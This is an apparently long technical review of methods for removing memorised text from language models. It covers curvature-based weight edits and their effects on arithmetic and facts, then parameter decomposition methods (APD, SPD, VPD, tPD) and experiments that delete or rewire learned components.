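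Merullo and colleagues generated text only by greedy decoding, and other decoding methods can recover more memorized passages. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a different edit on an earlier OLMo model. They generated 21 continuations of each prefix using greedy decoding, random sampling and beam search (which tracks several likely continuations at once), and counted a passage as recovered if any of the 21 came close to the original. They recovered 24.45% of 634 passages, although they had edited the model specifically against each one. They did not test the curvature edit, so it is unknown how many of its apparently forgotten passages could be recovered the same way.

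The curvature edit raises the 7B model's perplexity on ordinary text by 20%, and BSN raises it by 24%. However, BSN better preserves the original model's ten most likely tokens, with an nDCG@10 of 0.97 against 0.91 for the curvature edit. A possible explanation for both results and the printed samples is that BSN leaves most predictions alone but badly damages a few, which raises perplexity sharply, while the curvature edit shifts many predictions slightly. At 1B, BSN also has the lower perplexity, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the curvature edit raises perplexity less holds only for the larger model.

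### A near-tie with truncation

On the 7B model, truncating the SVD works about as well as the curvature edit. The difference between 16.1% and 17.5% on 512 quotations is about seven quotations, which could easily be chance. Truncation has slightly lower perplexity, and both score 0.91 on nDCG@10. The clearest difference is in near misses, where truncation leaves 12.9% of quotations with only one or two tokens wrong and the curvature edit leaves 7.7%. Merullo and colleagues also found garbled text in two samples from the truncated model and none in samples from the curvature-edited one.

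This casts doubt on the claim that curvature is the right basis for separating memorised text. If a method that ignores curvature does as well, the edit's success may not depend on curvature.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that truncation and the curvature edit may remove similar parts of the weights. A weight matrix might amplify most strongly the input directions in which activations are largest, which are also the directions to which K-FAC assigns high curvature on the input side. They did not test this alignment directly, but one detail supports it. The gate matrix near layer 20 was among the few places where singular vectors separated memorised from clean text, and the best truncation cuts most heavily into the gate matrix of layer 21. If so, truncation works where it happens to remove what the curvature edit would, and the editor has to search for such a place.

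It is also possible that many kinds of damage stop recitation, since one wrong token is enough to spoil a 48-token suffix, while ordinary text does not have to match an exact wording. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant attention heads, a different part of the network, also suppresses verbatim memorisation in GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models. Merullo and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which would be to delete randomly chosen components until perplexity rises by the same amount, then count how many passages the model still recites.

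The results favour curvature more clearly in the 1B model, where the curvature edit leaves 27.7% of quotations intact and truncation leaves 39.6%. With around 650 quotations, that gap is far too large to be due to chance. The curvature edit also has slightly lower perplexity. In the 7B comparison, however, the two methods edit different layers, each chosen by its own search, so the results compare two tuned procedures more than two ways of sorting the same components. The paper does not report which layers the 1B edit changed, so it is unclear whether the same is true there.

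That omission also makes the work harder to replicate. In the only public attempt, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, omrifahn, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, notes that the layers are unspecified and guesses 11, 12 and 13 by scaling from the larger model. The instructions name a checkpoint that appears to belong to the previous OLMo generation, so even a successful run would not be an exact replication.

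*K-FAC Memorization Suppression* also plans a variation that would rank components by λ_i μ_j |C_ij|² instead of λ_i μ_j alone, where C_ij is the component's coefficient. The new score is twice the predicted rise in loss from deleting the component. If this ranking removed as much recitation with less damage, there would be little reason to sort by curvature alone. The project's description lists the original paper's scores as targets but gives no measured results of its own.

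### Random labels in an image model

The image experiment is a fairer comparison. Merullo and colleagues used the vision transformer they had trained with random labels on 10% of its images, so they knew exactly which labels it had memorised and what the true labels were. They edited both MLP matrices in the first and last layers and kept 75% of the curvature mass. Truncation also worked best on those two layers.

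| Edit | Memorised images given their random label | Memorised images given their true label | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Truncated SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

Here the methods change the same layers and remove the same share of memorised labels, but the curvature edit recovers more true labels and is more accurate on new images. This is the best evidence that curvature identifies memorisation better than singular values do.

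If the edit had removed only the memorised random labels, the network should treat the mislabelled images like ones it had never seen. It classifies 66.5% of them correctly, which is close to its 71.7% on new images. It still gives the false label for 3.5% of the mislabelled images. That is small but well above chance, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a random guess would match the false label about 0.1% of the time.

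The same network trained without any random labels reaches 77.2% accuracy on new images, so the edit recovers 4.7 of the 10.2 percentage points lost to the false labels. Elsewhere in the paper, Merullo and colleagues give the unedited accuracy as 68.7%, which would reduce the gain to 3 points. Part of the remaining gap probably exists because deleting a false label doesn't teach the network what it would have learned from the true one.

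The edit improves the image model's general performance but worsens that of the language models. The labels the image model memorised were deliberately wrong, so losing them is unlikely to do harm. A language model's rarely used weights also hold correct and useful information, which the edit can remove.

### Facts and sums

Merullo and colleagues ran the 7B model on a range of benchmarks before and after editing. The edited model's scores were 95 to 106% of the original's on logical reasoning, 93 to 99% on questions that come with a text containing the answer, 74 to 86% on factual questions with no text supplied, and 66 to 74% on maths that relies on arithmetic.

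| Benchmark | Unedited | Curvature edit | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench-Hard (27 mostly reasoning tasks) | 49.9% | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| TriviaQA, with the relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA, without it | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA (facts, no text supplied) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% |
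| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1% | 26.3% | 25.1% |

The two versions of TriviaQA show that the edit mainly affects retrieval. The model loses 13.2 points when it has to recall the answer from its weights and only 4 when the answer is in the text it is given. BSN has the opposite pattern, with losses of 1.4 and 5.2 points.

Within BigBench-Hard, the damage is just as concentrated. Object counting falls from 62.4% to 39.6% and multi-step arithmetic from 29.2% to 11.6%. These two tasks account for about 60% of the net loss across all 27, and the other 25 fall by an average of one point. The next largest drop, 8.4 points, is in a task about whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point, which also involves adding up steps. BSN's losses are more scattered. It drops 16.8 points on object counting, but also 18.4 on putting adjectives in the correct order and 17.6 on judging whether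 statements about sport are plausible.

Merullo and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic problem with an example from GSM8K. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both calculate, in the same words, that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, and both write the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gets 260, and the edited one gets 220.

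A GSM8K score can change for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026), suppressing about 16,000 parameters of a Qwen3 model raised its GSM8K score substantially but made little difference under more flexible marking, which suggests the gain came from answer formatting. The sheep answer, by contrast, is in the right format but wrong. Merullo and colleagues say that not every edited answer follows the original as closely as this one, and they do not report what share of the new errors are purely arithmetical.

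The evidence that logical reasoning survives the edit is good overall, but weaker than it looks from the percentages. On three BigBench-Hard tasks about tracking objects as people swap them, the unedited model already scored about as well as guessing (34.8% with three options, for example), so the edit could hardly have lowered those scores. The largest improvement, from 76.4% to 81.2% on true-or-false expressions, comes to about 12 questions if the task has 250, which seems likely because its scores are in steps of 0.4 points.

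Merullo and colleagues also give a true-or-false problem that the edited model gets right and the original gets wrong. Both models wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true. The original then joins this result to the remaining "False" with "or", while the edited model uses "and" and reaches the correct answer despite the earlier error. Because the edited model corrects only one of the two mistakes, the example is weak evidence that the edit improves reasoning.

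Guessing also complicates the comparison between groups. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects, has up to ten options per question, so a model that knows nothing would score about 10%. The mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, which is 68% of the original score but only about 43% of the original margin over guessing. GSM8K requires a numerical answer, so guesses are rarely correct. Correcting for guessing would probably leave the ranking of task groups much the same, but the smooth change in results from recitation to reasoning depends partly on how each test is scored.

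The curvature edit reduces accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Merullo and colleagues compared accuracy before and after the edit on 26 kinds of factual relation. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changed by a few points or not at all. On one of the rarest, a company's chief executive, accuracy fell by 78% of its original value. The frequency ranking is approximate because it uses a proxy for frequency and comes from an earlier model trained on different data.

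This is the expected result of averaging curvature over ordinary text. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, improved answers about rare facts with their truncations. They chose cuts that helped on a given task, whereas Merullo and colleagues used the curvature edit and chose cuts that stopped recitation.

### Why arithmetic suffers

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorised the answers to individual problems, or it may calculate with precise structures that only a few inputs use. Memorisation is at least feasible for small numbers. The paper's simplest arithmetic test uses two-digit additions and subtractions, and there are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another.

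Both explanations predict that arithmetic should depend on low-curvature components, so the damage from the edit does not distinguish them. The activations do not distinguish them either. Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly different inputs activate the flat end of the spectrum relative to the sharp end. They found that this ratio is higher for two-digit sums than for clean text, and much lower for questions answered from a supplied text than for memorised passages. Across tasks, the ratio closely matches how much accuracy each task loses. This shows that sums and memorised passages use some of the same directions, but it does not show what those directions do when the model adds.

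Work on other models suggests that arithmetic relies on narrow structure. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises recent evidence that arithmetic emerges from collections of "heuristic neurons" rather than a single coherent algorithm. Goodfire mentions features that correspond to adding numbers in specific ranges. Such a rule covers many sums, including ones absent from the training data, so it isn't a memorised answer. But each rule is useful on only a small fraction of text. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* found that removing the parameters most linked to maths sharply lowered maths scores, while scores on a general knowledge exam and a reading test stayed fairly stable.

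Some researchers who find such structure don't think it is a patchwork. Merullo and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's 2025 finding that language models use trigonometry to do addition, which would be a sophisticated general method.

Removing almost any part of a model's weights may also damage arithmetic. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from three language models and found that performance on school maths and coding could collapse while summarisation stayed largely stable. To test calculation separately from writing long answers, they gave the models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially reduced accuracy on these problems. Arithmetic has less room for error than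 most tasks because each problem has one right answer, and a slightly disturbed calculation gives a different number.

BSN is probably only weak evidence against this explanation. It raises perplexity more than the curvature edit does and still keeps 90% of the GSM8K score, but it leaves most of the model's ordinary predictions alone, so it probably disturbs most calculations less. Truncating the SVD would be a better control because, on the 7B model, it matches the curvature edit on recitation and nDCG@10 and nearly matches it on perplexity. Its effect on arithmetic would help show whether the curvature edit's arithmetic loss is specific to removing low-curvature components, but Merullo and colleagues report benchmark scores only for BSN and the curvature edit.

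The memorisation explanation could also be tested directly. If the model stores individual answers, the edit should damage sums that are rare in the training data more than equally difficult common ones. Merullo and colleagues compared common and rare facts in this way, but not sums. For now, narrow but reusable structure is the more plausible explanation, mainly because of the evidence from other models.

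Goodfire calls the edit "heavy-handed" and suggests that further training might restore skills such as arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. After they removed whole layers from a Llama model, its score on GSM8K fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Training it on the original model's own solutions to similar problems raised the score to only 51.5%. But removing layers is much cruder than the curvature edit, so arithmetic may be easier to restore after the curvature edit.

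Other researchers have taken up the same curvature estimate for nearly the opposite purpose. *CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) use K-FAC to find low-curvature directions and then write new edits into them, on the grounds that changes there should leave existing abilities alone. According to *CurvDelta*, if no permitted direction has curvature above κ, a change ΔW to a layer's weights adds at most

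½ κ ‖ΔW‖²

to its estimate of the loss on the data to be preserved, where ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the weights. By this estimate only a small change is safe, and the curvature edit makes a large one.

The bound also protects only abilities represented in the curvature data. If arithmetic is rare in the sample, it adds little to the measured curvature, even if the model's users depend on it heavily. Adding more worked sums to the sample should raise the curvature of the components that perform them, and might stop the edit from deleting those components. Merullo and colleagues do not report trying this.

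## How parameter decomposition learns components that can be switched off

The curvature edit ranks components by their average effect on a large sample of text, so it can delete a rare skill along with a rare passage. Parameter decomposition instead trains a set of components that add up to the network's weights, together with a function that predicts which of them the network needs for each input. If some components matter only when the model recites a particular passage, an editor can try deleting only those.

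The approach depends on Bushnaq and colleagues' assumption that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. A network that used all of its mechanisms to the same degree on every input could not be split into parts with separate jobs.

### Removable in any combination

Braun and colleagues set out three requirements in January 2025. The components must sum to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible, spanning few directions and few layers. Later versions also require that, on any input, removing any combination of the unneeded components, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. This requirement matters more for editing than the other three.

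This is much stricter than requiring only that all the unneeded components can be removed together. Suppose a sum is padded with a matrix C and its negative, as in the first section. Removing both changes nothing, so they would pass a test that switched off every unneeded component together. Under the stricter rule, both count as needed because removing only one changes the output. The requirement that few components be needed then discourages including them.

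The rule also excludes the lookup table described earlier, which has one component per training input. Components that an input doesn't need must be safe to leave switched on, but each component in the lookup table is a complete set of weights, and adding a second set to the first would generally spoil the result.

The inputs determine which sum meets these requirements. The matrix W from the first section, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), can be split into A and B by singular value or into its two columns.

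| Input | Needed from A and B | Needed from the two columns |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | both |
| (1, −1) | B | both |
| (1, 0) | both | first |
| (0, 1) | both | second |

If the network mostly receives (1, 1) and (1, −1), A and B are the better description. If it mostly receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), the columns are the better description. A singular value decomposition returns A and B in either case because it doesn't use the input data.

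### APD: keeping the top k

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), gives every component its own value for every weight in the network. Training repeats three steps.

1. Run the original network and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
2. Add up only the components with the highest estimates, k per input on average, and run the network with that sum as its weights.
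3. Adjust the components so that this output comes closer to the original.

Throughout training, the loss penalises the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of all components. It also penalises the components' singular values, which pushes the components towards low rank.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy models small enough for the right answer to be known. In the simplest, the network receives five numbers, squeezes them into two, and tries to recover the original five:

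output = ReLU(W^T W x + b)

W has two rows and five columns, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Few of the five inputs are non-zero at any time, so the network can give each one its own direction in two-dimensional space, even though the five directions cannot all be perpendicular. After training, they point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The network uses a column of W only when the corresponding input is non-zero, so a correct decomposition returns each column as a separate component. APD found all five columns, but its versions were about 10% too short.

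Several faults prevent APD from being used on much larger networks. A hundred components take up as much memory as a hundred copies of the network. The user has to choose k in advance, which requires knowing how many mechanisms a typical input uses, and the method finds the right answer only in a narrow range of settings. A gradient predicts the effect of slightly changing a component, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. The shortening came from a conflict between two penalties, because the penalty on singular values shrinks the components and the penalty on the sum of the components requires them at full size.

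### SPD: scores and random masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced most of this procedure. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents u v^T. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a subcomponent can be stored as 3,840 numbers, while a full-size component takes about 2.4 million. Each matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, as the five-input model requires.

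In place of gradients and a fixed k, SPD trains a function that gives each subcomponent a score g between 0 and 1 on each input. This score is its causal importance. A score of 0 is a prediction that removing any amount of the subcomponent will leave the output unchanged, and a score of 1 that none of it can go. Training checks these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) r

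where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask therefore falls somewhere between the score and 1. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.95, which allows the removal of up to 5% of a subcomponent but doesn't require it.

The matrices A and B illustrate how the scores reach their final values. On the input (1, 0), A contributes (2, 2) and B contributes (1, −1), so the original output is (3, 1). With A fully on and B multiplied by m, the output is (2 + m, 2 − m).

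| Score of B | Range of the mask | Range of outputs | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | (2, 2) to (3, 1) | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 | (2.6, 1.4) to (3, 1) | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 only | (3, 1) | 0 |

Training to reduce the error pushes B's score towards 1 on this input. On (1, 1), B contributes nothing, so a score of 0 doesn't reduce accuracy. A separate penalty pushes all the scores down. Without it, the function could give every component a score of 1 on every input and reproduce the network perfectly.

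SPD's full loss has four terms: the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents, the output error with random masks in every layer, the same error with masks in one layer at a time, and the penalty on scores. The penalty applies to the scores, not to the size of the weights, so it does not shorten the subcomponents. On the five-input model, their directions match those of the true columns to three decimal places, and their lengths are 99.3% of the true lengths.

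Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a harder version with a two-by-two identity matrix (which returns its input unchanged) in the middle of the network. The network uses this matrix on every input, so the correct decomposition has five subcomponents for W plus two that are always on and sum to the identity. SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents per matrix but used only these seven in total. APD failed on this model.

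In a third toy model, the supposedly known answer is uncertain. The model has 100 inputs and 50 neurons, and it computes a simple function of each input. APD and SPD both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one per input. For the matrix leading out of them, APD again found about 100 pieces, which Braun and colleagues accepted as correct. SPD found 50 that are always active together, in effect one mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result came from a badly chosen k, but they admit they had not been sure beforehand which answer to expect. SPD is also sensitive to one of its settings, the penalty on scores. If the penalty is too high, SPD splits the output matrix into roughly one piece per input, and the scores fall well below 1.

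### VPD: searching for the worst combination

Random masks proved too weak a test for language models. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each shift some output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. With all of them on, the shifts cancel. Random masks typically move the output by only about 0.3, but switching off just the 5,000 that push upwards moves it by 50. A decomposition can therefore have a low error on random masks even though other masks would ruin the output.

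In May 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for such combinations during training. For each batch of text, an optimiser adjusts the numbers r by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible, and training then updates the subcomponents and scores to reduce the error. The optimiser can only move masks within the permitted range, so it can't change the mask of a subcomponent with a score of 1.

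An unlimited search would be too strict. In the example with 10,000 small shifts, the subcomponents might all belong to idle mechanisms that add only a little noise, yet the search could line up that noise and make the subcomponents look active. Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to find systematic flaws instead. For example, someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology deletes one fixed set of subcomponents and then uses the model on all sorts of text. That set is very unlikely to match the noise in any particular sentence. So when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same r for each subcomponent across a whole batch. In training they use a method that needs less compute, carrying the values of r over from one batch to the next and changing them by only three small steps each time.

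The full loss has five terms.

| Term | What it penalises | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | The same under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The sum of g^p over all subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that matter on many tokens | 0.0001 |
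| Size of the remainder | Squared entries of W minus the sum of its subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

The weights differ so much because the quantities they multiply differ greatly in size. At the end of training, the average squared entry of the remainder was 0.0000024, while the importance term was about 1,100. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. With p = 2, a score of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty, but with p = 0.4 it adds about 0.4, so small scores tend to drop to zero late in training.

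Frequency minimality discourages subcomponents from doing two unrelated jobs, which the rank-one format allows. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents did one job when v·x was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. Splitting such a subcomponent in two doesn't reduce the importance penalty, because a subcomponent that matters on 1,000 tokens adds 1,000 units, and two halves that matter on 500 tokens each add the same total. The frequency term adds n log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent that matters on n tokens, so the split reduces it from about 9,970 to 8,970.

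The researchers applied VPD to a transformer they had trained on part of the Pile, a public collection of text and code. The model had four blocks and 28 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents across 24 matrices and used 9,972 of them. On average, 205 were important at each token position.

How closely the subcomponents reproduce the original model's performance depends on which are switched on. The original model has an average loss of 2.71 on new text. The loss is 2.72 with every subcomponent on and the remainder removed, and 2.84 with random masks. Subcomponents that score zero still have some effect, because the loss is 2.94 when only those that score above zero are on. The original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training computation.

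Adversarial search makes a bigger difference. The worst masks it finds give a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore changes the model's output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this need not matter if nobody is likely to pick those combinations in practice, though they also think a better decomposition would be more robust than theirs. Their argument is reasonable for an edit that deletes a few subcomponents, but weaker for one that deletes hundreds, because nobody has checked which large combinations are safe to remove.

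VPD takes a lot of computation, much of it to produce the scores. In SPD, a tiny network scored each subcomponent from the single number v·x. VPD instead uses one large transformer that reads the activations entering all 24 matrices, including those at later tokens, and scores every subcomponent at once. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times the number of weights being decomposed. The run took 400,000 steps, each on 64 sequences of 512 tokens. By a rough count, decomposing the model took about four times as much computation as training it. Applying VPD to a new model also means tuning the learning rate (the optimiser's step size) and the penalty on scores, which may take several runs.

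### Targeted decomposition and the catch-all component

Someone who wants to remove one behaviour doesn't need most of those 9,972 pieces. Targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), by Vigouroux and Sharkey, searches only for the subcomponents that process chosen target data, which can be as narrow as a single prompt or as broad as a programming language.

An ordinary decomposition of the target data alone gives components with large side effects, as the first section described. Vigouroux and Sharkey show why using the five-input toy model with the identity matrix in the middle. Suppose the target is the second input, so the network only receives multiples of (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A subcomponent that reads v = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives v·x = 1 on that input, and so does one that reads, say, v = (7, 1, −3, 0, 5). The two are equivalent in training because the other four entries are always multiplied by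 zero. But deleting the second subcomponent would also disrupt the first, third and fifth inputs.

Requiring everything to sum to W does not help, because other subcomponents can make up the difference. In the toy experiment, the target-only decomposition produced many subcomponents that had no effect on the target and had arbitrary weights everywhere else.

tPD therefore trains on two streams of data at once: the target, and a non-target stream of ordinary text from the model's training distribution. It also gives each matrix a catch-all component, which is whatever remains of W after subtracting the learned subcomponents. During training, the following matrix takes the place of W:

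W′ = Σ mᵢ uᵢvᵢ^T + m_Δ (W − Σ uᵢvᵢ^T)

The second term is the catch-all component, which has its own mask m_Δ and, unlike the subcomponents, can have any rank. If every mask is 1, the sums cancel and W′ = W. The mask rules differ between the streams.

| Stream | Subcomponent masks | Catch-all mask |
|---|---|---|
| Target | worst case between the score and 1 | worst case between 0 and 1 |
| Non-target | random between the score and 1 | always 1 |

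On target data, the optimiser can remove the catch-all component completely, so the subcomponents have to produce the right output without it. On non-target data, the catch-all component always stays on and adds nothing to the penalty on scores. The penalty applies to the subcomponents in both streams, at double strength on non-target text. Leaving a mechanism in the catch-all component therefore lowers the penalty if the mechanism is used only on non-target text, and the remaining subcomponents have to interfere with non-target text as little as possible.

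With m_Δ = 1, the formula simplifies to

W′ = W − Σ (1 − mᵢ) uᵢvᵢ^T

which is the original matrix with a fraction of each subcomponent deleted. Training on non-target text thus rehearses the very deletions that an editor would make, and penalises any change they cause.

When tPD targets the second input in the toy model, it finds one subcomponent per matrix. The subcomponents for the matrices on either side of the identity matrix resemble those from a full decomposition, but the one for the identity matrix is only the slice that carries the second input. When tPD targets three inputs, it recovers the whole identity matrix.

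A narrow target can also cause tPD to merge mechanisms that a full decomposition would separate. If two subcomponents in the same matrix are always active together on the target data, in constant proportion, tPD may return their sum as one subcomponent. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran tPD on the four-block model with just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and found 77 subcomponents. In the full decomposition, the same two prompts activate 1,708. An editor who needs finer subcomponents has to add target data on which they activate separately.

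Targeting specific inputs saves a lot of computation. On the toy model with 100 inputs, a target of three inputs needed room for as few as five subcomponents per matrix instead of 100, and training converged in about 500 steps instead of 2,500. Vigouroux and Sharkey then targeted all the CSS code in the Pile (CSS sets the appearance of web pages). This decomposition found 1,638 subcomponents in the four-block model and took about 7% of the operations that the full VPD decomposition had required.

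The estimate counts the multiplications in each forward pass, treats a backward pass as twice the computation of a forward pass, and ignores minor operations. The CSS run had an eighth as many steps as the VPD run, although each step processed two batches, and the network that computes the scores was about a tenth of the size. By the same rough count, 7% of the VPD run's computation is still roughly a third of what was used to train the model.

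Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the CSS decomposition is at least as accurate as the full one, with a KL divergence of 0.45 under adversarial masks, and uses about 90 subcomponents per token. But it only has to explain CSS, which is probably much easier to predict from a few mechanisms than the whole Pile.

### What training leaves untested

In all the methods that use masks, a subcomponent with a score of 1 on an input always has a mask of 1, so training never runs the network without it on that input. The loss therefore measures whether removing unneeded subcomponents is harmless, but not what happens when someone removes a needed one, as an editor does to erase a behaviour.

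The penalty on high scores creates some indirect pressure, because a score should stay high only if removing part of the subcomponent changes the output. But any change is enough. The model might lose the memorised completion and give a sensible alternative, or it might produce nonsense because the subcomponent also did something that every line of code requires. It might even still produce the completion, if another part of the network can supply it.

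Permanent deletion also affects more tokens than masking does. Cao and colleagues treat the score, which determines when a component takes part, as a piece of the mechanism alongside the component's two directions. An edit to the weights can't include the score, so it removes the component at every token. In training, each token has its own masks, so if a subcomponent matters at one token but not at the next, training keeps it on at the first and tests removing it only at the second. Permanent deletion changes the first token's activations too, and attention can carry that change to later tokens. If removing a subcomponent has small side effects in training, deleting it will therefore probably have small side effects too, particularly on text that never uses it, but this isn't guaranteed on text where some tokens do.

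This makes editing a partly independent check on the decomposition. If deleting a subcomponent doesn't affect the model's output on unrelated text, that mostly confirms that training achieved its objective. It is more informative if the deletion also removes one behaviour without affecting similar ones, because the loss has no term for this. Vigouroux and Sharkey call rewiring, which swaps the write directions of two subcomponents, a stricter test than deletion, since training only scales subcomponents down and never changes where they write while keeping what they read.

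## Deleting and rewiring learned components: the experiments

Researchers have edited learned components in only a few cases, all in models much smaller than the 7B model from the curvature experiments. The largest of these models have 12 blocks and are roughly an eightieth the size of the 7B model. The parameter counts below exclude the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

| Behaviour | Model | Edit |
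|---|---|---|
| Completing "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" | 12 blocks, 85 million parameters | Delete the components responsible, or swap what they write |
| Predicting CSS code | 4 blocks, 28 million | Keep only the CSS components, or delete single ones |
| Closing an angle bracket | The same 4-block model | Delete two components |
| Completing emoticons | The same 4-block model | Give one component a new output |
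| Naming the sport of two athletes | GPT-2-small, about 85 million | Remove one or two components per fact |
| Predicting German | The same 4-block model | Rescale one component |

### Erasing "np" and "pd"

Python programmers nearly always import the libraries numpy and pandas as "np" and "pd". A model that has read enough code completes "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" the same way. This is about as simple as memorised text gets, because the model only has to produce one token after a three-token prompt. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran tPD on a 12-block transformer, with only these two prompts as the target data and ordinary Pile text as the non-target data, and found 248 subcomponents.

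They then deleted each subcomponent on its own and measured how much the model's predictions changed on each prompt. Some deletions affected only the numpy prompt, some only the pandas prompt, and some both. Every subcomponent mattered to at least one prompt, because the catch-all component holds everything that neither needs. Some of those that mattered to both, such as the ones active at the beginning of every line, also mattered to ordinary text, so an editor has to leave them alone.

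Deleting the subcomponents specific to one prompt removed that prompt's completion entirely, while KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. Changing two tokens' probabilities from 90% and 10% to about 85% and 15% produces a divergence of about 0.01, so an edit with side effects this small should seldom change which token is most probable.

The side effects are small because of how tPD trains its components. As the first section described, deleting any subcomponent trained on only the two prompts badly disturbed the model's behaviour on other text.

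The side-effect test uses general Pile text, excluding sequences that contain either prompt. Lines that import other libraries are probably a tiny share of that text, so the test could miss damage to the model's predictions on them. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the two completions as a relatively easy target because they are short and tied to specific tokens. They expect removing knowledge about the world to take more work, both in choosing the target data and in designing the edit.

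An edit is easier to trust if a second decomposition would find the same components. Vigouroux and Sharkey checked this on the four-block model with the same two prompts. Two runs from different random starting points found very similar read directions. The write directions also agreed well, though less so in the attention matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. They also decomposed each prompt separately, and 69 of the 77 subcomponents from the joint run had a close match in the separate runs: 18 for numpy only, 19 for pandas only and 32 for both.

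### What a deletion can't show

A completion can disappear because the deleted component stored it, or because the component did something more general that the completion relied on.

Bushnaq and colleagues found components of both kinds when they studied how the four-block model closes an angle bracket. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Two MLP subcomponents, one in the third block and one in the fourth, contribute most directly to this prediction.

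| Deleted from the model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The subcomponent in the third block | 0.243 |
| The subcomponent in the fourth block | 0.158 |
| Both | 0.046 |

The lost probability went to other symbols, including a closing round bracket. The model therefore still tended to close the bracket but no longer predicted the right kind, which suggests that these two subcomponents help to select the angle bracket specifically.

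Deleting one attention subcomponent in the last block also destroyed the prediction, but probably for a different reason. Bushnaq and colleagues think this subcomponent sets the typical size of the activations and does nothing specific to brackets. The probability of ">" alone would not have distinguished it from the other two. All these figures come from a single prompt.

### Making the model import numpy as "pd"

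A swap avoids this ambiguity because it should produce a particular new behaviour. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from writing "np", but very few would make it write "pd" after numpy and "np" after pandas. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried a swap on the 12-block model.

The swap needs two subcomponents in the same matrix, one specific to each prompt. Each keeps its read direction v and takes over the other's write direction u. The components may respond with different strengths, so the editor also rescales the write directions. Let a₁ be the value of v₁·x on the numpy prompt and a₂ the value of v₂·x on the pandas prompt. The swap then makes two replacements:

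```
u₁v₁^T  becomes  (a₂/a₁) u₂v₁^T
u₂v₂^T  becomes  (a₁/a₂) u₁v₂^T
```

On the numpy prompt, the first new component contributes (a₂/a₁) × a₁u₂ = a₂u₂, the same as the pandas component originally contributed on its own prompt. If a₁ is 2 and a₂ is 6, the numpy component's new output vector is 3u₂.

Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of subcomponents, both in block 9. One pair is in the attention matrix that determines what information moves between tokens. It copies information from the library's name to the word "as", where the model makes its prediction. The other pair is in the matrix that leads out of the MLP.

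The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including when the lines occurred in natural code. KL divergence was below 0.1 on most tokens of ordinary text, a looser limit than the 0.01 for deletion. In the two-token example, a divergence of 0.1 corresponds to changing a probability of 90% to about 72%. Predictions also stayed essentially the same in unrelated places where the original model predicts "np" or "pd".

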